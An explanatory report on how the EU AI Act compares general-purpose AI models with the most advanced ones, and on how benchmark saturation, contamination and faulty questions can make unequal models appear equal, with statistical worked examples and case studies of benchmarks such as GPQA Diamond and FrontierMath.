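# Benchmark saturation and contamination in deciding whether an AI model matches the frontier

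## What does EU law ask a comparison with the most advanced models to show?

AI researchers compare models using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called the test set, with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. Companies publish scores when they release a model, and customers and rivals use them to judge how close it is to the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In the European Union, this comparison can also determine a company's legal duties. The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, attaches extra duties to models as capable as the most advanced ones, and it lists benchmarks among the evidence for identifying them.

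The relevant part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The usual example is the large language models behind chatbots. A company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its "provider". All providers must, among other things, keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" must also evaluate the model with standardised protocols and adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. They also lose the exemptions that the Act otherwise grants to open-source releases. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

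### The statutory test

A model falls into the systemic-risk class primarily by having "high-impact capabilities". Point 64 of *Article 3* in the European Commission's AI Act Explorer, an online edition of the Act, defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This definition is entirely a comparison and specifies no level of performance or list of skills.

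Article 51(1), quoted here from the European Commission's edition, gives two ways for a model to belong to the class. Point (a) covers a model that has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Point (b) covers a model that the Commission decides has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those in point (a). The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that the Act sets up.

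Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. Training compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, describes it as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and calls for benchmarks to supplement it. The recital also says these benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. This is a demanding standard, because a benchmark can't predict how two models differ if the stronger and the weaker get the same score.

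Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so through delegated acts, secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 and names no benchmark, although outside experts have drafted a benchmark-based method for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

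The Commission must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII when it uses the second route, designation by decision. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a compliance firm's copy of the list, gives the first four as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Point (e) covers benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, along with the model's autonomy and access to tools. The European Commission wrote, in answer to questions about AI agents, that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for a designation. Recital 111 also mentions the number of business and end users. The Commission can therefore designate a model because of its reach without claiming that it performs like a frontier model, and benchmark comparisons matter only where the designation relies on capability.

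None of this changed in 2026, when the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The adopted text (Council of the European Union, 2026) does not amend Articles 51 and 52 or Annex XIII. Its changes to Article 3 concern the meaning of "safety component" and two new definitions of smaller companies. Article 97, on delegated acts, restates the Commission's power under Article 51(3), which runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

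### The two situations in which parity is argued

Disputes about whether a model matches the frontier can arise on either side of the compute threshold.

Below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the Commission has to make the case that a model has high-impact capabilities. On the wording of Article 51(1)(a), a model trained with less compute can have such capabilities as a matter of fact, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept that the extra duties start as soon as a model meets the condition. But a footnote in the same guidelines removes much of the practical effect. Until a delegated act adds benchmarks or indicators, the Commission regards only compute as triggering the duty to notify, through either the 10^25 threshold or a separate threshold for companies that modify a model already in the class. On this view, a provider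 whose smaller model reaches frontier scores does not have to notify the Commission. The Commission must identify the model itself and then designate it, normally under Article 52(4) and the Annex XIII criteria, and the provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision.

Article 52(5), in the European Commission's *Article 52*, allows a designated provider to request reassessment no earlier than six months after the designation, giving "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. Newer and much stronger models from other companies might well count as such a reason, since they change what the provider's model is compared with, but the article leaves this open.

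A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. One way to do this is to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to those capabilities. The Commission's guidelines put the burden of producing evidence on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Showing that the matter is uncertain would presumably not be enough.

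As for what the provider may bring, the guidelines start with benchmark results, which can be actual or forecast. The Commission also strongly advises providers to supply anything else that bears on capability:

- the model's architecture and number of parameters;
- the number of training examples, and how the provider curated and processed the data;
- the training techniques;
- input and output modalities, expected tool use and expected context length (how much text the model can take in at once).

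The Commission will weigh all this against the compute figure, including how far it exceeds the threshold, so a provider at 10^26 FLOP has a harder case to make than one just over the threshold. If a model has high-impact capabilities, the Commission treats the provider's safeguards as part of complying with the duties and does not accept them as a reason to exempt the provider.

Forecasts are on the list because a provider may have to argue about parity before its model exists. Developers plan their compute in advance, and the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. Without a finished model to test, the provider would have to extrapolate from smaller models to a predicted score ("scaling analyses", in the guidelines) and compare it with the measured scores of models already on the market. Any error in the forecast would add to any flaws in the benchmark.

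A provider that submits arguments with its notification must still meet the duties while the Commission considers the arguments. Before the Commission rejects them, the provider receives a draft decision, has a right to be heard and can see its file. After a rejection, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The Commission can reverse an acceptance if the facts change substantially or turn out to have been incomplete or misleading, so a test score that later proves wrong can reopen the case. The Commission can also still designate the model later.

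The guidelines date from 18 July 2025. They bind no one except, in practice, the Commission, which says it will base enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines still seem to be current, as the European Commission's official web page for them, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, listed no revised version in April 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update, gives dates in April and July 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models, but it describes the content of the 2025 document, so the dates are more likely a mistake than a sign of a new edition.

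### A moving comparison, and the word "recorded"

The definition refers to the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever a better model appears. The European Commission writes that it does not take high-impact capabilities to mean "a fixed level of capabilities", and that it will ask whether a model is amongst the most advanced "at the time of notification". An earlier Commission Q&A likewise ties systemic risk to the state-of-the-art models "at any given point in time". A score that supports a finding of parity one year may therefore no longer support it the next.

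The compute threshold, by contrast, stays at 10^25 until the Commission amends it. As training methods improve and hardware gets cheaper, more companies cross the threshold with models well behind the frontier, and some may approach the frontier with models below the threshold. In both cases, someone has to compare the model's capabilities directly with those of the most advanced models.

The Act refers to the most advanced "models" in the plural, so a newcomer need not equal the single best one, but it does not specify how many models belong to the group. "Capabilities" is also plural, and the definition does not settle whether matching the frontier in mathematics is enough if a model trails it badly in long computer-based tasks.

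The definition also uses the word "recorded", which neither Article 3 nor recital 111 explains. It could be loose drafting for "found in", and the Commission's own FAQ omits it when paraphrasing the definition. The more natural reading is that somebody must have measured the capability in a frontier model and kept the result. On that reading, a parity finding (a legal conclusion that a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models) needs at least two measurements, one of the candidate and one of a reference model, the frontier model it is compared with. The reference model's measurement has to exist already, or someone has to make it.

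If no one has run the reference model on a benchmark, the candidate's score on that benchmark can't show that it matches the reference model, however high the score is. A laboratory's unreleased model doesn't raise the threshold as long as no record of its abilities exists. The record can also grow after a release because, according to recital 111, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. The text doesn't specify who must do the recording, whether the record has to be public or how old it may be. Those gaps matter because two scores are comparable only if the tests behind them were the same in the relevant respects.

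### How a weaker model can appear to match

Suppose a reference model correctly answers 95 of the 100 questions in a benchmark. A weaker candidate model would answer 92 on its own ability, but its training data included a web page with three of the eight questions it would have missed, along with their answers. It reproduces those answers, so both models score 95. On 100 harder questions that neither model has seen, the reference model answers 60 correctly and the candidate answers 35.

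The tie at 95 is a false match, a result that shows two models as equal although one is more capable. Saturation and contamination caused it. Saturation means that a benchmark loses its ability to distinguish the top models as their scores approach the maximum. On the easier test, a wide difference in ability produced a gap of only three questions. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants of them in a model's training data, then closed that gap.

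If the Commission accepted the 95s as accurate, the provider of the lesser model would have to run frontier-grade evaluations, incident reporting and security for a model that does not warrant them. That is a serious burden for a small company or an open-source project. The opposite error, missing a real match, leaves a model of frontier capability outside these duties. No one is then legally bound to assess or reduce its systemic risks, and the public is exposed to them. Contamination can cause this error too. If only the reference model was trained on the benchmark questions, its score will be too high, and an equally capable candidate will seem weaker.

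Which error a poor benchmark makes more likely depends on who has to prove the point. A provider contesting the presumption needs a test that shows a gap between its model and the frontier. A saturated benchmark can't do this, because a tie near the ceiling leaves the presumption standing even if the model is weaker. The provider may even have to argue that its own published scores are inflated. When the Commission pursues a model below the threshold, the same tie looks like evidence for the Commission's case, and the provider must explain why equal scores do not mean equal capabilities.

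## How can a test make unequal models look equal?

In the example of the two scores of 95, the easier test hid most of the difference between the models before contamination played any part. Test designers call this the ceiling effect.

Item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew out of examinations for people, puts a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty on the same numerical scale. (The theory calls a question an "item".) In its simplest version, known as the one-parameter logistic or Rasch model, the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between the two:

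chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Researchers now apply the formula with language models as the test-takers. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), for example, uses it to estimate how hard individual benchmark questions are.

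### The ceiling effect in numbers

Suppose the candidate has an ability of 3 and the reference model an ability of 4. Both take two 198-question tests, an easy one with questions of difficulty 0 and a hard one with questions of difficulty 3.5.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate (ability 3) | 95.3% | 37.8% |
| Reference model (ability 4) | 98.2% | 62.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 2.9 | 24.5 |
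| Gap in questions | about 6 | about 48 |
| Standard error of the gap, in points | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| Gap in standard errors | 1.65 | 5.0 |

The reference model is one unit of ability ahead of the candidate on both tests. On the easy test, the candidate misses only about nine questions, so the reference model can outscore it by at most about nine. On the hard test, the candidate misses about 123, which leaves far more room for a better model to score higher.

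The last two rows of the table concern luck in the choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample of all the questions its designers might have asked. A different sample would have given a different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a score p on n questions, it is √(p(1−p)/n). For a gap between two scores, it is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Statisticians usually call a gap significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because luck alone would produce a gap that large between equally good models only 5% of the time. The gap on the hard test easily exceeds this threshold, but the gap on the easy test does not, so someone who saw only the easy test's scores would have no good statistical reason to call the reference model better.

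These figures assume that the two models make their mistakes independently. Models tend to find the same questions hard, which gives a question-by-question comparison a smaller standard error than a comparison of totals, as Miller shows and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) restates. If the models' right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula would put the easy gap at about 2.2 standard errors, enough to count as significant. But this calculation needs each model's result on each question, which the two published totals don't provide. Related questions, such as several about one passage or one question repeated in many languages, increase the standard error because their answers are not independent. Miller found that the true standard error can be three times the naive one.

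More questions also help. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, includes a calculation of how many questions a test needs to detect a given gap with 80% probability. In this example, the standard formula gives about 570 easy questions or about 62 hard ones. A long enough easy test could therefore separate the two models in principle, through rare mistakes on simple questions. Using that test to judge performance on hard questions would require assuming that a single ability determines performance on both. The Rasch model makes that assumption, but *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that models can differ systematically in which questions favour them.

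Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, and their average scores can obscure the results on the questions that best separate the models. If 20 of the 198 questions had difficulty 3.5 and the rest had difficulty 0, the 20 hard questions would contribute almost as much to the gap as the other 178 (4.9 questions against 5.2). Questions that every model answers in the same way contribute nothing. Land and Bikel (*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, 2026) analysed the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. They removed 1,685 questions for this reason before fitting their statistical model.

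### Faulty questions lower the ceiling

A perfect model would score below 100% on many real benchmarks, because some questions are ambiguous, leave out necessary information or have a wrong answer in the key. An automatic grader that rejects correct answers would also lower its score. The highest score a perfect model could get is the benchmark's effective ceiling.

Suppose 5% of the questions on the easy test have a wrong key and both models always lose the mark on them, so neither can score above 95%. The candidate scores 90.5% and the reference model 93.3%, so the gap shrinks slightly, from 2.9 points to 2.8. In standard errors it shrinks much more, from 1.65 to about 1.0, because the formula for totals counts the marks lost on faulty questions as chance variation. A question-by-question comparison avoids most of this shrinkage, giving a gap of 1.6 standard errors, because both models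 fail the faulty questions and the failures cancel out.

Wrong answer keys can also favour the weaker model. On a faulty multiple-choice question, a strong model usually picks the true answer and loses the mark, while a weaker one is more likely to pick the wrong answer that the key marks as correct. If the candidate picks that wrong answer on 10% of the faulty questions and the reference model on 2%, the gap drops to 2.4 points.

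Land and Bikel use this pattern to find errors. They fit a version of item response theory in which each question has its own upper limit, the chance that an arbitrarily strong model gives the answer in the key. For each question, they then test whether the models' answers fit better with stronger models becoming ever more likely to match the key, or ever less likely. The second explanation fitted better for 874 questions, and 81% of these were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the questions the method did not flag. GPT-5.4 made those judgements from the opinions of several strong models, so they are only an approximate check. A low upper limit can also mean that a question is sound but too hard for every model in the sample, which makes the effective ceiling difficult to estimate from scores alone.

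People have checked some benchmarks by hand and found widely varying rates of faulty questions. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took samples of fifteen older benchmarks and checked every question that at least one leading model got wrong. They report errors in about 5% of GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems on which the best models then scored about 95%. On GSM8K and three other benchmarks, the share of faulty questions was larger than the error rate reported for frontier models. These counts are minimums, because the method misses a faulty question if every model's answer matches the key.

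Harder benchmarks can also contain errors that hold down scores. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 expert-level questions from many fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 668 of them sound as released, repaired 1,143 and could not resolve the other 689. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the repairs, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. The researchers work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models and so has an interest in the results of such tests. A perfect model could have scored higher on the original than the 27% of questions found sound, since it could still have given the expected answer to many of the unclear ones. The highest achievable score is therefore unknown, but it may have been well below 100%.

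Even a benchmark's owner can underestimate how many errors it contains. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch AI wrote *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together about 42% of the benchmark.

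### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated only if its top models score near the ceiling and are statistically indistinguishable. They call it stagnated if the top models are indistinguishable but do not score near the ceiling. The definition of saturation leaves out human performance because models that have all passed the human level may still differ measurably from one another.

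Stagnation can also produce a false match. For example, suppose 60% of a test's questions have difficulty 0 and the other 40% have difficulty 10. The candidate and the reference model pass nearly all the easy questions and fail nearly all the very hard ones, so they score 57% and 59%. Both scores are well below the maximum, but the test has no questions in the range where the two models differ. A later model with an ability of 10 would solve half of the very hard questions and score well above both. Akhtar and colleagues also expect that new kinds of model can make a stagnated benchmark able to separate models again. No future model can do this for a saturated test, because there are hardly any marks left to gain.

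A tie at 60% is therefore stronger evidence of parity than a tie at 95% only if the test has enough questions of suitable difficulty. On the hard test from the first example, a score of 50% would be consistent with an ability between about 3.2 and 3.8. On the easy test, a score of 96% would be consistent with an ability between about 2.6 and 4.4, a range that includes both the candidate and the reference model.

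### An index of saturation

To compare benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues calculate an index from the scores of the five best models:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of that gap

S is close to 1 when the five scores are nearly the same and approaches 0 as they spread out. The researchers call saturation very high when S is at least 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01, and very low below that. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied.

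The researchers calculate the index's standard error using an "effective size" of n^0.5, the square root of the number of questions n, instead of n itself. A test of 198 questions therefore counts as if it had 14. They do this because the benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the ordinary formula, the largest benchmarks would have such small standard errors that almost any difference between models would make them look unsaturated.

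If the reference model and the candidate rank first and fifth, R is 0.44 on the easy test and 1.34 on the hard one. This gives a high index of 0.82 for the easy test and a low index of 0.17 for the hard one, which fits the hard test's greater ability to separate the models. But the result depends heavily on the exponent. An exponent of 1 would use the actual number of questions, and an exponent of 0 would treat every test as a single question.

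The table below shows how the index changes with the exponent. The row for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, uses the scores that Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists for 1 September 2026, with the best model at 95.45% and the fifth at 93.94%. The last three rows start from Akhtar and colleagues' figures for MATH-500 (mathematics problems), LiveBench (a regularly updated general test) and Humanity's Last Exam.

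| Test | Questions | Gap, first to fifth | Exponent 0 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 198 | 2.9 points | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Hard test | 198 | 24.5 points | 0.88 | 0.17 | below 0.01 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 1.5 points | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 point | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.97 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

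MATH-500's label changes from very high saturation to low when the index's exponent rises from 0.5 to 1, although its scores stay the same. Across Akhtar and colleagues' whole sample, only 18% of the benchmarks kept their label when the exponent rose to 1, and only 23% when it fell to 0. When the best score was compared with the third-best instead of the fifth-best, 48% kept their label. The benchmarks' ranking was much more stable, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92, and most of the changes in label were to a neighbouring one. The index can therefore support the claim that one benchmark is more saturated than another, but a label such as "high" depends a good deal on the choice of exponent.

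An exponent of 1, which uses the real number of questions, can label a test "low saturation" even when it has found no real difference between models, though it seems the natural choice. Among five equally able models, luck alone typically puts the first and fifth scores about 1.6 ordinary standard errors apart, which would give an index of about 0.07. Some damping is therefore sensible, but there is no statistical reason to choose the square root in particular.

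By the same calculation, five equal models taking a 198-question test would typically get an index of about 0.82 with the researchers' exponent. The easy test gets the same index when the best model is a full unit of ability ahead of the fifth, so a high index is a warning that we can't tell from the scores whether the models are equal.

The damping also makes the index unsuitable for testing whether two particular models differ significantly. Akhtar and colleagues count top models as statistically similar if R is at most 1.96. By that rule, the two models on the hard test count as similar, even though one beats the other by 24 points, or five ordinary standard errors. The top models on Humanity's Last Exam would also count as similar, with an R of 1.23, yet the researchers describe that test as strongly discriminating. A Commission official or provider comparing two models should use the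 real number of questions and, if possible, the question-by-question results.

The index also does not separate saturation from stagnation, because it measures only how close the top scores are to each other. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 at scores of about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues read this as stagnation. They have no independent estimate of each benchmark's ceiling, so they use the best observed score instead. The leading models on a tied test are always close to that score, so telling saturation from stagnation requires an audit of the questions. If a fifth of LiveBench's questions were faulty, 79% would already be near its effective ceiling.

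GPQA Diamond, which companies still quote, is one example. On Vals AI's list, three questions separate the first and fifth models, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) also calls GPQA "clearly saturated". In Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, the two highest scores, 96.3% and 96.1%, both belong to GPT-6 Astra, at different settings. A score of 96.3% leaves about seven questions unsolved, either because the questions may be faulty or because the model may have failed them. Land and Bikel did not try to judge the GPQA answers, because doing so requires expertise in each subject.

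### When both models have mastered the task

A tie near the ceiling can be correct, because both models may be able to do everything on the test. Calling such a tie a fault of the benchmark would be unfair to the model that caught up. Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself, and say that convergence near the ceiling of a valid, well-designed test of a clearly defined capability may reflect genuine mastery.

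A score around 95% is weak evidence that a model has mastered the skill being tested. Vendrow and colleagues write that scores commonly level off at 90–95%, after which researchers blame the remaining errors on bad questions and move on to a harder benchmark. When they removed or corrected the bad questions, real failures remained, and on most of the cleaned tests none of the models they tried got everything right. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Those were the leading models of January 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI wrote that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly failed one GSM8K question, but that such failures seemed harder to find and probably mattered little in practice.

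A test can show that two models have both mastered its material only if someone has checked the questions, so that the highest achievable score is known, and both models reach that score without having seen the questions in training. The test also needs enough questions, because a model that answers all 198 correctly could still have a true failure rate of up to 1.5%, at 95% confidence. That might be good enough for school arithmetic, but in work where one mistake has serious consequences, a model that fails once in 70 attempts is not equal to one that fails once in 10,000.

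Even a well-founded finding that an AI model has mastered a task shows parity only on that task. In the Rasch model, a perfect score sets a minimum for an AI model's ability but no maximum. Two models with abilities of 6 and 9 would each most likely get every question right on the easy test, but on questions of difficulty 7.5, the weaker one would score 18% and the stronger one 82%. The Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, which are likely to lead on tasks that others have not yet mastered.

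A low score on a saturated benchmark is easier to interpret than a high one. If several frontier models score around 95% on a sound test and a provider's model scores 70%, the gap is far too large to be luck, and the provider can use it to argue that its model is behind.

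## How long do benchmarks keep separating the leading models?

GPQA Diamond separated the top models for about two years. When the test came out in November 2023, GPT-4 had the best score, 38.8%. By late 2025, the five best models in Akhtar and colleagues' data scored between 82.9% and 87.7%. On 198 questions, that gap is about 1.35 standard errors, less than luck alone typically produces among five equally good models. By September 2026, the gap had narrowed to three questions.

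### A survey of 60 benchmarks

To find out how common this is, Akhtar and colleagues started with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and a reasonably current leaderboard. They then added two from a search of highly cited papers and others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. The final set had 60 benchmarks, between 1 and 114 months old. A team of 23 annotators recorded the five best scores on each benchmark and properties such as its age, number of questions, answer format and known faults.

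Of the 29 benchmarks with high or very high saturation, 14 were in the very high category. Saturation was somewhat more common among benchmarks over 60 months old (54.5%) than among those under 24 months old (42.9%), but this trend is not statistically significant. Even with 20 benchmarks in each group, the 12-point difference would have a standard error of about 16 points. The survey therefore doesn't establish an age at which a benchmark should be presumed useless. A recent release date is also little reassurance, since more than two in five of the newest benchmarks were already saturated.

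When the researchers fitted a statistical model to all the properties together, age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation, which was higher for older and shorter tests. The result for length partly follows from how the index is calculated, because it uses a standard error that shrinks as a test gets longer. If the first- and fifth-ranked models score 95% and 92%, the index is 0.93 on a test of 100 questions and 0.48 on a test of 10,000. The finding about length therefore doesn't show that long tests stay difficult for longer.

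Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between multiple-choice tests and tests with open-ended answers. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Widely cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the association was not significant after adjusting for age. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, and the researchers cite ARC-AGI, a family of abstract puzzles, as one that had lasted. They suggest that age matters because developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed target, but they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause.

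The data come from public leaderboards, many of which omit the newest models. An old test may look unsaturated because its leaderboard lists a strong model and several outdated ones, or saturated because nobody has added a model that would score clearly higher than the rest. Some benchmarks have several leaderboards with different prompts or graders, so the researchers had to choose one. Each leaderboard also shows results from a single date. Comparing old benchmarks with new ones is a poor substitute for following one benchmark over time, particularly because a test that developers abandoned after a year would rarely have appeared in five reports.

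### The working lives of seven benchmarks

The table below tracks each of seven well-known benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) collected the August 2026 scores, mostly from developers' own reports. The FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 scores for other dates come from the organisations that run those tests.

| Benchmark | Released | Best scores | Does it still separate the leaders? |
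|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2020 | Above 90% for several models | No |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | November 2023 | 38.8% at release; 87.7% in late 2025; 94.1% in August 2026; 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra | No |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 2024 | 91.6% in August 2026 | Doubtful, with little room left |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | January 2025 | 64.7% with tools in August 2026 | Probably |
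| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 2025 | 92.5% in August 2026 | Doubtful, with little room left |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | July 2025 | About 5% at release; 13% later in 2025; 38% in March 2026; 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected set | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 (interactive puzzles) | March 2026 | 0.5% at release; 30.2% in August 2026; 62.7% in September 2026 | Yes, under the standard set-up |

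FrontierMath Tier 4 was one of the quickest benchmarks to saturate. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Epoch AI had declared the test saturated. Saturation took 14 months, and for part of that time the test was too hard to rank the leading models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that GPT-5 Pro's record score of 13% put it one problem ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test was best suited to comparing models between that stage and saturation, around when GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, as reported in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

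Under the Rasch model, a rise from 5% to 97.6% corresponds to 6.65 units of ability, or nearly half a unit a month. At a steady pace, the best model would have spent only roughly six months between 20% and 80%, where a difference in ability affects the score most.

However, some of the rise from 38% to 97.6% may come from corrections to the questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records faults in two problems in January 2026. According to its later changelog, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems in June and removed another seven. If all 19 had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the original set.

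Epoch AI already has a harder test. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved about two of them (3%). An equally able model would have about a one-in-eight chance of solving none of the 68, so for now the test is too hard to compare models of similar ability reliably.

ARC-AGI-3 still shows a wide gap between leading models, although the best score rose from almost zero to over 60% in six months. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports the first score in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5, the leader in August, had scored 30.2%. But GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when the foundation tested it with software features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory. Whether scores can still improve, and which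 ones are comparable, therefore depends on the software used with the model.

### Ties that do not last

Leading models can also tie on one benchmark while they differ on another. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) examines the scores of 34 models from ten developers on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. It reports that the five best models on SWE-bench scored within 1.3 points of each other, while their GPQA scores differed by up to 9.1 points. The paper takes this as a sign that SWE-bench is becoming less able to separate leading models. As a general rule, it recommends replacing a benchmark when the spread of its top five scores is less than a fifth of the spread on the newer test.

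Those two figures describe different groups of models. In the paper's data, the 1.3-point spread comes from a group that includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the 9.1-point spread comes from a group that has GPT-5.2 Pro in its place. The table below shows the spreads recalculated consistently, along with the effect of five models released in April 2026, after the paper's cut-off.

| Models included | The five models compared | SWE-bench spread | GPQA spread | Ratio |
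|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34, to March 2026 | Top five on SWE-bench | 0.9 points | 9.1 points | 0.10 |
| All 34, to March 2026 | Top five on each test | 0.9 points | 3.0 points | 0.30 |
| With the April releases | Top five on SWE-bench | 7.0 points | 7.3 points | 0.96 |
| With the April releases | Top five on each test | 7.0 points | 2.4 points | 2.9 |

With data up to March, the rule gives opposite answers depending on how one chooses the five models. With the April releases added, it no longer favours replacing SWE-bench at all. The change came from one model, Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 87.6% when the next best had 80.9%. The paper predicts a SWE-bench spread below 2 points by December 2026. A spread above 5 would refute this, and the spread was already above 5 in April. The earlier tie at 81% was closer to stagnation than to saturation, although some of the later gain may come from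 exposure to the test's problems, which OpenAI has reported for this benchmark.

Amin also finds that scores on the two tests rise together, with a correlation of 0.72 across the 34 models. This mostly reflects the difference between older and newer models. For the 15 entries that score at least 75% on SWE-bench, the correlation is about 0.02, or 0.25 without Claude Sonnet 4.6, an outlier. Correlations usually fall when scores span a narrow range, as they do among the leading models. Even so, a high SWE-bench score doesn't help much in predicting how a leading model will rank on GPQA.

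The paper presents the five April models as confirmation because their GPQA scores all fall within its predicted range. That range extends 16 points in each direction, so the scores were unlikely to fall outside it. One of the five, GLM-5.1, has the same two scores as its predecessor GLM-5, which was in the original data.

Models that tie on one test can still differ on another. MiniMax M2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.2% and 80.6% on SWE-bench, but 85.2% and 94.3% on GPQA Diamond, a gap of about three standard errors. Test settings can matter almost as much. GPT-5.4 scored 84.2% on GPQA Diamond with ordinary computing effort and 92.0% with very high effort. This 7.8-point difference is more than twice the 3.0-point gap between the best and fifth-best scores in the March data.

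### Measures that still show a gap

Combining many benchmarks into one score, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does, can reveal differences between models that older benchmarks no longer show. Epoch AI uses the index to estimate how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are behind closed ones. It estimates that the best open models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026, or by 8 points on the index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart.

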